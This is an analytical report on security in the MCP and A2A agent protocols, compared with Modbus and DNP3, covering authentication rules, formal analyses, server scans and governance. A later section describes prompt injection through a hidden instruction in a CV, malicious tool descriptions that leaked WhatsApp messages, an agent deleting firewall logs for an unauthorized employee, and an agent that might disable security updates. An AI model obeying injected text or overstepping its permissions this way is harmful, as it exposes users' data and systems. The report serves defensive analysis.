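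The July check on the authorization server also has an insecure fallback, somewhat like DNP3's. An authorization server SHOULD include its name in its reply, and the client must compare this with the name it recorded earlier. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that finds no name proceeds without the check, unless the server has announced that it always includes one, in which case the client must reject the reply. This keeps older servers working, and an attacker cannot bypass the check by leaving out the name if the server has made that announcement. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

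### A2A up to version 1.0

Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after its launch. By 2026 the protocol had reached version 1.0, which *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. An agent card can require credentials such as OAuth tokens, API keys (fixed secret strings) and certificates. Each agent authenticates only the agent that called it directly.

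An agent's owner may sign the card but does not have to. Lotfi and colleagues describe this signature as the protocol's only way to verify an agent's identity at discovery, although the TLS certificate of the website hosting the card also gives some assurance. The specification recommends (SHOULD) or permits (MAY) many other important safeguards but does not require them.

### Access, approval and logs in MCP

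In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA wrote that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, but it gave no counts. It based the guidance on published research, known incidents and the November 2025 version of the MCP specification. The July 2026 version changed some of what the NSA criticised.

The NSA's broadest criticism was that the protocol made access control optional and did not tie sessions to identities. Servers that authenticated callers often gave them all the same permissions, so a caller who needed only to read data might also be able to delete it. The July version removed sessions, which broke compatibility with older software, and each request is now independent, but access control is still optional.

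The NSA also objected that MCP did not require tokens to expire or set rules for replacing them. This was probably too strong. For applications that cannot store a secret securely, the July text requires authorization servers to keep replacing refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials used to obtain new access tokens. The July changelog does not list this rule as new, so it probably predates the NSA's guidance. The criticism holds for access tokens, because MCP recommends a short lifetime but sets no maximum.

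The rules for user approval have changed less. The NSA found that an approved server could often change its tools or gain access to more data without the user being asked again. It cites a demonstration in which a server changed after installation and the user's WhatsApp messages leaked without notice. The July version requires a server to state how long its list of tools stays fresh, and it lets a client ask to be notified of changes. Both help the host notice a change, but the changelog lists no new requirement to ask the user again.

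MCP also left the contents of audit logs to implementers. According to the NSA, many implementers recorded only basic operational data or nothing. The July version standardised the names of the fields that link records of the same tool call, so an operator can follow a call from the host through the server to any service the server uses (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps an investigator only if the companies involved kept their records.

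The NSA recommended putting signatures, expiry times and replay protection into the messages themselves, because MCP relies on TLS for integrity. DNP3 Secure Authentication works this way. None of the changes to MCP listed for July adds such protection.

### Broken rules and missing rules

In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, compared MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols with 11 principles of their own. For example, every agent should have a verifiable identity, sensitive actions should need explicit consent, and every operation should leave an audit record. The principle for delegation is:

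`delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]`

Agent A can therefore pass to agent B only permissions that A originally had. If the planning agent may only read a user's calendar, it cannot give the vendor's agent the right to edit the calendar.

The researchers collected each protocol's rules, noted whether each rule was a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY, and translated the rules into a formal model. They then ran a model checker, a program that checks every state the model can reach for one that breaks a principle. They found 33 violations in the five specifications.

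The models contained only two or three agents. Any violation found in them is still valid, but a principle that held might fail with more agents. The DNP3 proofs were stronger in this respect because they covered any number of sessions.

A "violation" here does not always mean that somebody broke a rule. Zheng and Zhang distinguish four cases:

- The protocol has a compulsory rule. MCP servers MUST sanitize the output of their tools, which means removing harmful content, but the reference software did not do this.
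- The protocol only recommends the protection. MCP's rules on logging are an example.
- The protocol has no such rule, but the researchers think it needs one. A2A has none on consent, audit records or the limits of delegation.
- A whole part of the protocol is incomplete. The negotiation protocol ANP, for instance, describes only vaguely how a session ends.

Only the first case, a broken MUST, shows that software does not conform to its specification. A missing rule may be a serious weakness, but it is a violation only if one accepts the researchers' view of what the protocol should contain. Zheng and Zhang do not publish the full results by protocol and principle, so readers cannot tell how many of the 33 belong to each case.

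It is also unclear which version of MCP was tested. The paper cites the November 2024 version but quotes authorization rules, which that version did not have. The total of 33 is therefore better read as evidence that agent protocols in general leave a lot unspecified than as a count of faults in today's MCP.

Zheng and Zhang also modelled five combinations in which a program called a bridge passes work between two protocols or two servers. They ran 21 safety checks, and 20 failed. For example, an action that requires consent in one protocol may not require it when it arrives through another. The bridge's own actions may also be missing from both protocols' audit records.

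None of the protocols has security rules for bridges, so it is unsurprising that there are so many failures. The problem resembles the gap in the records when a Modbus gateway loses its log.

### Eleven guarantees missing from A2A

Lotfi and colleagues asked what could go wrong in A2A 1.0 even if every party followed every MUST and SHOULD in the specification and turned on every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards. Developers would therefore have to go beyond the specification to close any gap the researchers found.

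Researchers used a language model to break the A2A specification into 929 statements, from which they built a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched for sequences of permitted steps that would defeat one of the specification's own security goals. The search produced 17 candidates, and automated checks accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand, confirmed 11, rejected four and found one duplicate. They examined only what the search had produced, so A2A may have other gaps.

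The 11 findings amount to guarantees that A2A 1.0 does not give:

- Identity: Nothing guarantees that an agent has the skills on its card, that a client knows which signing keys to trust, or that the original user's identity survives delegation.
- Access: Nothing guarantees that only authorized clients can join a conversation, that updates stop once a client loses access, or that an earlier check still holds when several clients act at once. There is also no guarantee that notifications go to a verified address or that a task's authority stays within its original limits.
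- Integrity: Nothing guarantees that a result delivered in pieces arrives intact.
- Availability: Nothing prevents agents from waiting for each other in a circle or a paused task from waiting forever.

The researchers reported the two most severe gaps to A2A's maintainers. One is that the longer conversation connecting several tasks has no owner, even though each task belongs to an authenticated client, so one client's confidential information could influence the answer another client receives. MCP servers could have a similar problem. Since July 2026, those that need to remember earlier requests have given the client an identifier to send back, and the server has to check that the client presenting it is entitled to use it.

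The other gap is the loss of the user's identity, which closely resembles the fault in DNP3's user authentication. Suppose the planning agent asks the vendor's agent for a route, and the vendor's agent passes part of the work to a third agent, which needs access to the user's account with a toll company. The request for access travels back to the user, but A2A has no standard field to show which agent made it or how many agents it passed through. To the user, the request seems to come from the planning agent, and the toll company has no better information, so neither can make an informed decision about granting access.

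Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that carries the original user's identity and the chain of agents. They also want credentials that work only for the intended recipient, so that an agent in the middle cannot reuse them. They argue that the protocol should define this protection, because it works only if every agent in the chain enforces it. Adding the proposed protection removed the problem in their formal models of the conversation, identity and skill gaps. A2A's technical steering committee has responded to the report and is working with the researchers on the specification.

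### Required, optional or absent

In the table, "optional" includes protections that a specification recommends but does not require. The A2A entries are based on the analyses by Lotfi and colleagues and by Zheng and Zhang.

| Protection | MCP, November 2024 | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the caller | Absent | Optional | Each agent declares its requirements in its card |
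| Limits on what a caller may do | Absent | Optional, through scopes | Required for tasks, absent for conversations |
| Credentials restricted to one recipient | Absent | Required if the server uses authorization | Absent for credentials that agents forward |
| Signed description of tools or skills | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| User's consent before an action | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| Audit records | Optional | Optional | Absent |

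MCP has improved most in authentication and permissions, where it could adopt existing OAuth rules. It has changed much less in consent and audit records. A2A has stronger rules for access to individual tasks. But it leaves out consent and audit records, even though its tasks may pass through several companies.

### Why the designers left security to implementers

Since its first version, the MCP specification has stated that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. Model Context Protocol (2024) therefore asks implementers to build consent and access controls into their own applications. This is largely reasonable for consent, because a server has to trust the host to ask the user. That reason does not justify making authentication optional, because a specification can require every server on a network to reject callers without a valid token, and a tester can easily check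 whether a server does so.

A2A keeps each agent's workings hidden, which protects trade secrets but also prevents a client from checking what a remote agent does with the client's data. Secrecy does not explain why the user's identity gets lost between agents, because an agent could pass on a signed statement of who started a task without disclosing anything about its model or tools.

The MCP maintainers also wanted a small core. In the first version, every implementation had to support the basic messages and the rules for opening and closing a connection, and developers could choose among the other features. Thaler and Aboba found similarly light first versions among successful internet protocols. This design also suits a server that offers public weather reports, since there is little need to identify its users.

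The NSA, however, warns that a developer may put a weather server online without restrictions and later reuse it to handle sensitive data about people or property at a location. The owner then has to add authentication to a server already in use, and any client that does not support authentication will lose access.

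## Can MCP and A2A still be changed, and who decides?

Both protocols can still change. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers published a version that deliberately broke compatibility with all earlier ones. Four months later, most public servers whose version researchers could determine still supported only older versions. The maintainers can make a protection compulsory in the next version, but they cannot make anyone install that version. Large clients, customers and legislators have more influence over whether people adopt it.

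### Half a billion downloads a month

Developers usually build MCP clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. In July 2026 the four best-supported SDKs had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of installations because automated systems often download the same SDK again each time they rebuild a program.

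Scans give a better idea of how many servers are running. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began looking for them. By 6 May, the count was over 21,000. Most of the increase probably came from the new scan finding existing servers, since the true number can hardly have grown by two-thirds in eight days.

There is less evidence on A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organizations back A2A and that companies use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The number of backers does not show how many agents depend on the protocol.

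### The version a server reports

In the Censys scan, 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version of MCP. The maintainers had published two later versions, in June and November 2025, although Censys called the March version current. At face value, these services were two versions behind, which would be strong evidence of lock-in.

However, the version a server reports depends on the version the scanner proposes. Under the Model Context Protocol rules of June 2025, a server that supports the client's proposed version must reply with that version, even if it also supports a newer one. If Censys' scanner proposed the March version, an up-to-date server that still supported it would have reported March.

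A later study, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), proposed the November 2025 version to a random sample of servers from MCP's official registry. In November 2026, 523 servers replied with a version, and the results were very different from the earlier ones.

| Version reported | Censys, April 2026 | Wang and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
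| November 2024 | 1,034 (8%) | 17 (3%) |
| March 2025 | 11,189 (89%) | 103 (20%) |
| June 2025 | 131 (1%) | 65 (12%) |
| November 2025 | 88 (1%) | 338 (65%) |
| Other or none | 78 (1%) | 0 |

Part of the difference may be real, because seven months passed between the scans and owners who register a server may also maintain it better. But the Censys figure is weak evidence that servers are out of date. The second scan provides better evidence. When it proposed the November 2025 version, about a third of the servers answered with an older one, which suggests they did not support the November version.

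### Listing tools and running them

Many scans check only whether a server lists its tools without authentication, and some servers that do so still require a credential to run a tool. In 2025, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported 1,862 exposed servers, and all 119 that the researchers checked by hand listed their tools without authentication. Censys found 11,379 services that listed at least one tool, including about 90 with tools named `run_command` or similar. Censys did not call any of these tools, so its scan cannot show how many services would have run a stranger's command.

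In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined what credentials servers require. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and 7,973 of these responded as live MCP servers. They manually checked 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
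|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 41% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29% |

The researchers conclude that any client could use the tools on the 3,233 servers that lacked authentication. Most of the servers they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 41% indicates how often owners leave out authentication, but the share of servers where a stranger could do serious harm is probably much smaller.

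Servers with authentication had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many could have exposed private information or let an attacker take over an account. The sample was not random. The researchers could test only servers that let a new client register itself automatically, and strict corporate access controls forced them to exclude 316.

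In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* found authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 servers. Some of the 380 may still reject callers without credentials, because a server without OAuth can authenticate callers in another way. The study therefore separately counts the servers that run tools for callers without credentials.

The newest figure is that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, according to *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a blog post from 2 December that uses data from AllMCPs. This does not show that security has worsened since the 41% figure, because the two studies found their servers in different ways. Both also leave out servers on private networks and on users' own computers.

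### The break of July 2026

Before July 2026, an MCP client and server opened their connection with a handshake. The client sent its name and a proposed protocol version, and the server replied with the version to use and, in many cases, a session ID. The client then included that ID in every later request. A company that ran its server on several machines therefore had to send each client back to the same machine or give all the machines a shared record of sessions.

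The July version of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any of the company's machines can answer it. But a client that supports only the new version cannot connect to a server that supports only the old ones. The protocol's maintainers wrote that the change "needed a clean break". They froze the text on 21 May and left ten weeks for testing. The four best-supported SDKs were ready on the day of release.

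MCP's maintainers replaced the way every connection begins when the protocol was less than 21 months old, which is good evidence against lock-in. Schneider Electric, by contrast, tried to replace Modbus/TCP and could not.

However, the July change benefited those who had to do the work. The code-hosting company GitHub could stop storing sessions in a database, which saved one database operation on every request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Thaler found that internet protocol transitions are easiest when the people who bear the burden also benefit. Compulsory authentication would give server owners more work, while much of the benefit would go to the people whose data the server holds, so owners would probably adopt it more slowly than they are adopting the July version.

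Nordic APIs warns that switching will be a lot of work for owners who wrote much of their code around sessions, and that nothing forces them to switch while the old version still works. AI coding tools can now do much of the rewriting, but the owner still has to decide to switch, test the result and install it.

Another argument is that interfaces for AI agents can change faster because a language model can adapt, much as a person copes with a redesigned website. API Evangelist (2026) discusses this argument and rejects simple answers for and against it. The argument is plausible for a tool's name or inputs, which the model reads, but it does not apply to the handshake or token checks, which ordinary code handles without the model.

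### How far servers and clients have moved

By the end of July, several large providers supported the new version, and the Agentic AI Foundation wrote that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately". The random sample by Wang and colleagues shows much slower adoption. They contacted the same 1,000 registered servers on 24 October and 24 November without logging in.

| Versions the server supported | 24 October | 24 November |
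|---|---|---|
| Older versions only | 499 | 400 |
| Both old and new | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Unknown, because the server required a login, did not respond or gave another answer | 374 | 451 |

Among servers that revealed their version, the share with only older versions fell from 80% to 73%, partly because some old servers stopped responding, including 46 on a single host. An August preprint by Sunkavalli, which Wang and colleagues cite, had found the new version on 3 of 188 servers. It used a different method, so its figure can't be combined with the later ones to show a trend.

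The researchers could follow 422 of the servers that appeared to support only older versions in October. A month later, 27 of them supported the new version, and none had dropped the old ones. But 17 of those 27 may already have supported it in October, when a login requirement blocked the researchers' check. Excluding all the servers that blocked that check, 10 out of 386 added the new version.

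If 27 in 422 servers moved every month, half of the old ones would have moved after about ten months. At the lower rate of 10 in 386, that would take a little over two years. One month of data cannot establish a steady rate, but both estimates are far shorter than the ten years that the water utility in the earlier example needs to replace half its outstations.

The nearest comparable figure for clients comes from an August 2025 study, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which only 95 of 341 clients supported the connection method MCP had introduced that March. Anthropic wrote on the day of the July release that support would reach its Claude products "soon".

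Wang and colleagues advise clients to keep the old handshake as a fallback for reaching the many servers that still use older versions. The fallback does not itself reduce security, because authorization is optional in both old and new versions. But it would if a later version made authentication compulsory, because a server could avoid the requirement by staying on an old version for as long as clients accepted it. The MCP specification sets no date for retiring old versions.

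### Twelve months' notice

With the July version, the maintainers also adopted a policy to make future breaking changes less sudden. Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* requires them to mark a feature as deprecated at least twelve months before removing it, and to explain what developers should use instead, if anything.

The wait can be much longer than twelve months. Suppose the core maintainers decide in January 2027 to remove an insecure feature:

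1. The next version comes out in July 2027 and marks the feature as deprecated. The twelve months start on that day, not on the day of the decision.
2. The twelve months end in July 2028, but the maintainers can remove the feature only in a new version.
3. The next version comes out in November 2028 without the feature, 22 months after the decision.

These dates are realistic, since past versions have appeared three to eight months apart. The maintainers may leave a feature deprecated for longer, and an SDK may keep supporting it after they remove it from the specification.

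The notice can be as short as ninety days if a feature is an active security risk. This requires a published security advisory or documented attacks, and no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Optional authentication would probably not qualify, because an owner can reduce the risk by turning authentication on.

Automatic client registration shows why developers want notice before a feature is removed. It was the source of the most common flaws in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers they found offered it. Removing it immediately could have prevented new clients from registering with many of them. The maintainers deprecated it in July, and the earliest date for its removal is 28 July 2027, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026).

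The policy covers the removal of features but sets no notice period for turning a recommendation into a requirement. The maintainers could therefore require authentication in the next version. But they have written that they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm, and that developers who build for the July version should be able to adopt later versions without rewriting their connection code.

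### The maintainers and the foundation

Anyone may propose a change to MCP if a maintainer sponsors it. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and either of the two lead maintainers can veto the result. The Model Context Protocol governance page lists eight core maintainers, including the two leads, and this group could make authentication compulsory in the specification. They hold their seats as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, although some work for companies with a large stake in MCP. One of them, a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services, joined in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

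The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project keeps control of its own technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). A2A, which joined the foundation in August 2026, has its own technical steering committee.

The closest industrial precedent is the committee behind DNP3. MCP's maintainers can change their specification much faster than that committee could change its own, but they have no more power over server owners than the committee had over utilities.

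### Conformance tests

Since July 2026, a change to MCP's rules cannot become final until it has a conformance test, a program that checks whether software follows the rule. According to the proposal for this requirement, SDK developers had been working from the written text alone, and later tests sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. DNP3 had a similar problem with its unclear rule on sequence numbers.

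The maintainers use the results to rank the official SDKs. According to Model Context Protocol, an SDK must pass every test to reach the top tier and 80% to reach the second. The third tier has no minimum, so an SDK can perform badly and remain available. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in August 2026 the official PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. It failed 38 of the 39 scored authorization scenarios, and its developers had listed these failures as known gaps.

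The ranking covers SDKs, not the servers people build with them. A developer can use an SDK that passes every test and still put a server online without authentication, because the specification allows it. The 2014 trial of DNP3 products had the same limit, since it didn't test what utilities did with them.

### Clients and large customers

A client with many users can require more of servers than the specification does, because server owners want to reach those users. In July 2026, Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day. A company that runs such a directory can refuse to list a server that handles private data without authentication. But its rules apply to only a small part of MCP. The official registry had more than 31,000 entries with a usable remote address in October.

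Many other listings have no such checks. The security company OX examined 15,465 servers and found that the marketplaces listing them did no vetting, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some of the servers had addresses on expired domains, which a stranger could register.

A large client could insist on authentication between itself and a server, but could not easily check how that server protects its connections to other services. The Polish grid operator's rules had a similar gap, since they covered the link to a wind farm's controller but not the router beside it.

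Customers have already influenced MCP. Some organisations could not adopt it without central control over which servers their employees used, and Jaiswal describes an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization as a direct response. An administrator approves a server once, and employees then get access through their normal company login. The extension is optional, so it protects only organisations whose clients and servers both support it. DNP3's suppliers, by contrast, left out security features partly because their customers, the utilities, did not ask for them.

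### Standards bodies and the law

The IETF develops the OAuth standards on which MCP's authorization rules are based, but it does not control MCP. For example, the July check on which authorization server sent a reply comes from an IETF document, RFC 9207. MCP's maintainers could adopt new IETF standards for agents in the same way.

NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Private companies do not have to follow NIST's guidance unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The closest industrial precedent is IEC 62351, the international standard for securing power grid protocols. It has existed for years, but authentication is still not in general use on those protocols.

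The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal requirement. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including industrial controllers. Manufacturers must assess their products' risks and, where relevant, protect the products from unauthorized access and ship them with secure default settings. The duty to report exploited flaws took effect in September 2026, and most other requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

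The Act does not mention MCP or A2A, and it will cover only some of the software that uses them. A company that sells an MCP server as a software product will generally have to comply. A server offered only as an online service is usually outside the Act, unless it is a necessary part of a product from the same manufacturer. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also largely exempt. North American electricity rules similarly did not cover many of the local networks that used DNP3.

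Products put on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them. Some industrial controllers could therefore remain exempt for decades. The exemption will probably matter less for MCP servers, because their developers change and replace them more often.

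## What would authentication not solve for AI agents?

If MCP required authentication and every server adopted it, clients and servers could verify each other's identity. An AI agent could still do serious harm, because it acts on the text it reads, and a verified sender can supply text that misleads it.

### Numbers and text

A Modbus command has one fixed meaning. Function code `03` means "read registers" on every controller that supports it, and the reply contains only the numbers in those registers. A false tank level can still cause harm, because the control program may open the inlet valve when the tank is already full. But the false number can only trigger something the program already does with tank levels, so it cannot make the program send the utility's customer list to a stranger.

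An MCP tool often returns text, which a language model then interprets. In prompt injection, the model follows an instruction in text it was only supposed to read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Authentication and integrity checks would not help, since the candidate is genuine and nobody altered the file.

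Web databases had a similar fault called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a database command. Programmers can fix it completely by sending the command and the text separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that no such fix exists for language models. A model processes instructions and data as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train the model to prioritize its real instructions. Both methods reduce the risk, but David C thinks it may never disappear.

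### Tools that change after approval

The model chooses its tools by reading the descriptions that each server supplies. If an approved server later changes its descriptions, its certificate remains valid because the server's identity has not changed.

A misleading description can also affect how an agent uses other servers. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA cites, the server connected to WhatsApp was trustworthy. The messages leaked because the client was also connected to a malicious server, whose tool descriptions influenced the agent.

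A server can label a tool as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) warn that a dishonest server could use this label on a tool that deletes files. Clients must therefore treat a server's labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Even trustworthy servers can be dangerous when an agent uses them together. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, whoever wrote the untrusted content may be able to obtain the private data. Authenticating each server does not reveal this risk, because it comes from the combination of tools in the session.

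The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* recommends that companies keep a record of approved tools and block new or changed ones by default. This catches a tool whose description changes after approval, but not one whose description was misleading from the start.

### Acting with someone else's access

An agent can also use its own wide access on behalf of someone who has less. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies, gives an example. A company lets an agent change files on all its devices to install security patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them.

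Authentication could have worked perfectly here. The devices correctly identified the agent, and the agent may have correctly identified the employee, but nobody checked whether that employee was entitled to have the logs deleted.

The NSA describes a documented case in which users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf in all their repositories (collections of code), public and private. Because this access was genuine but much too broad, malicious or compromised tools could read private material and publish it in public repositories without the user's knowledge.

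Authentication would not stop an agent from carrying out a user's genuine instruction in a way the user did not intend. The six agencies warn that an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

### The engineering workstation

Industrial systems have a similar weakness. Engineers program controllers from a computer called an engineering workstation. An intruder who takes over this computer can use its keys to send valid commands that a controller with Modbus Security would accept. As with DNP3's withdrawn user authentication, the receiver can identify the sending machine but not the person directing it.

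The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that the logs also look legitimate when someone misuses a trusted agent, which delays detection.

Misdirecting an agent is often easier than taking over a workstation. An intruder has to break into the workstation, but an attacker may only need to get the agent to read some text, for instance in an email. This requires no credentials, and it can work even when the agent's software is running as designed. A utility can put extra protection around a few workstations, but an agent is exposed to attack through everything it reads.

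Authentication cannot establish that a genuine sender's command is a good one. It is still necessary, because permissions and audit records mean little if the sender's identity is uncertain. Clients need to identify servers too. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that MCP does not require a client to verify that a tool belongs to the expected provider, so a client connected to several servers may run the wrong tool.

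### An AI assistant for Modbus equipment

Developers have begun to connect MCP to industrial protocols. In Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, a controls engineer gives the example of an operator who types "Stop motor 3". Software between the AI application and the controller converts this into a register address and sends the command through Modbus or another industrial protocol. The engineer expects the MCP layer to add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which is too slow for control loops that must finish within 10 milliseconds but fast enough for an operator's request.

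*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that connects AI agents to industrial equipment. It has adapters for ten industrial protocols, including DNP3, and the researchers tested three: Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT. Each adapter is an MCP server that presents the equipment's functions as tools. The Modbus adapter has 17 tools, including some for reading and writing registers.

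The Modbus adapter has two main safeguards:

- The owner can disable all writing with a setting outside the model's control.
- The adapter rejects any number that does not fit in a 16-bit register, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535.

When an adapter rejects a request, it returns a structured error with the reason, so the AI application can distinguish a blocked command from a lost connection.

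The researchers ran 870 tests.

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 480 | All succeeded |
| Deliberate errors | 210 | The adapters returned a clear error every time |
| Heavy use and interruptions | 120 | One of the 12 scenarios, an MQTT restart, failed every time |
| Recovery after a restart | 60 | All three adapters could reconnect |

The MQTT failure occurred because the adapter did not reconnect within the one second that the scenario allowed. It did reconnect in the recovery tests, which allowed three seconds. Both safeguards worked in all 30 of their runs. The adapter refused to write when writing was disabled, and it rejected the value 70,000.

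These results show that the adapters work on simulated devices, but not that an AI assistant can safely operate a plant. The equipment was simulated on the same computer, and scripts, rather than a language model, made the tool calls. The range check offers little protection against a harmful command. If a register sets the valve's opening as a percentage, both 10 and 100 pass the check, and the adapter cannot determine which one would make the tank overflow.

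Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype has no permissions for individual users and no audit log, and that prompt injection could trigger unintended writes. The write setting applies to everyone using the same copy of the adapter, so a shift engineer and a trainee have the same access. For real plants, the researchers recommend adding individual permissions, logs of every write, authenticated connections to the equipment and human approval of safety-critical writes.

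### The controller behind the adapter

This kind of adapter has the same limit as any other gateway. Even if its developers added authentication for agents, an ordinary Modbus controller behind it would still accept commands from any computer that could reach it.

An AI agent that can run programs on a computer in the plant's network might be able to contact a machine's controller directly, without going through the MCP layer. The Control Design column claims that agents cannot bypass this layer, but that is true only if the network has no other route to the machine.

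Current AI models can navigate unfamiliar industrial networks. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a compromise at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The models were pursuing the testers' objectives, so the result does not show how often a plant's own assistant would misbehave. It does suggest that an owner cannot rely on an agent's unfamiliarity with the equipment for protection.

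The controls engineer also suggests a more reliable check inside the controller. The controller's program could reject any command to open the inlet valve while the tank is nearly full, no matter who sent it or whether it came through the adapter.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because a model can invent plausible but false information. Their main advice on control is:

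- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decision.
- Send data out of the OT network for the AI system to analyse, without giving that system permanent access back in.
- Keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI system fails.
- Log the AI system under its own identity, distinct from those of users and other machines.

Only sending data outward to an assistant gives stronger protection than giving it an adapter with write access. An assistant that receives only a copy of the tank readings can still give the operator bad advice, but it has no connection it could use to open the valve. The utility loses some automation because a person has to carry out each recommendation.

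If the equipment uses ordinary Modbus, the adapter or another gateway would have to authenticate each agent and record its commands to log the AI system separately.

The guidance is voluntary, and CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business systems. US agencies have since published ten practices, also voluntary, for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents involving AI agents in general (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

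### Is the protocol the wrong place to work?

If the model is the weak part, work on protocols may look misdirected, because no message format can make a model better at ignoring malicious text. The Model Context Protocol maintainers accept that their tool labels do not help a model resist prompt injection. On this view, developers should work on improving models and treat the protocol only as a way to carry messages.

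A limit enforced outside the model still holds when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a contractor's report misleads a water utility's AI assistant into trying to open a valve. If the write setting is off in the adapter that connects the assistant to the controller, the adapter refuses the command. IndustriConnect's tests used scripts, but the check works the same way for a model's request. This protection depends on the agent being unable to change the setting and having no other route to the controller.

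David C therefore advises developers to focus on safeguards that restrict what the system can do and do not depend on a language model. The Center for Internet Security similarly says of MCP that "a model request is not an authorization decision". The server or a gateway has to make that decision.

The objection is partly right, because many of these limits do not belong in the protocol. A company can confine an agent to an isolated environment or block its outgoing connections without changing MCP. But if the tool belongs to another company, that company's server must identify the caller and check what the caller may do. The two companies' software can exchange this information reliably only if both use the same format, which a protocol should provide.

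Limits imposed from outside an agent also make it less useful, for example by preventing it from opening the valve. An agent that can open the valve may still do so at the wrong time. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

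## Which permission features belong in the first version?

Authentication lets other software limit what an agent can do, though it does not improve the agent's decisions. Those limits depend on six features: a verifiable identity for the agent, a separate identity for the person it acts for, permissions for each action, delegation that can only narrow those permissions, fast revocation, and refusal by default when a check fails. Experience with Modbus and DNP3 suggests including a feature early if adding it later would mean changing both ends of a connection. MCP and A2A already have several versions, so for them the decision is what the next versions should require.

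### An identity for the agent

A Modbus request has no field for its sender, and few operators use the certificates added to the protocol in 2018. MCP does better when a server uses authorization, because a client can identify itself with a web address. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains that this identity depends on control of a domain. However, many copies of an assistant can share one address, so the address may identify the product but not the copy that sent a request.

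The 2025 A2A specification requires an agent to authenticate every request by the method its card declares. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists a plain API key as one option. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that such a key does not prove who is calling, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

A signed agent card helps the client identify the remote agent. Without a signature, an attacker can substitute a false card that redirects the client or removes the authentication requirement. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signing a card and checking a signature are separate settings, and both are opt-in (*Card Signing*). The client also needs a list of signers it trusts, because a stranger can produce a valid signature too (*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*).

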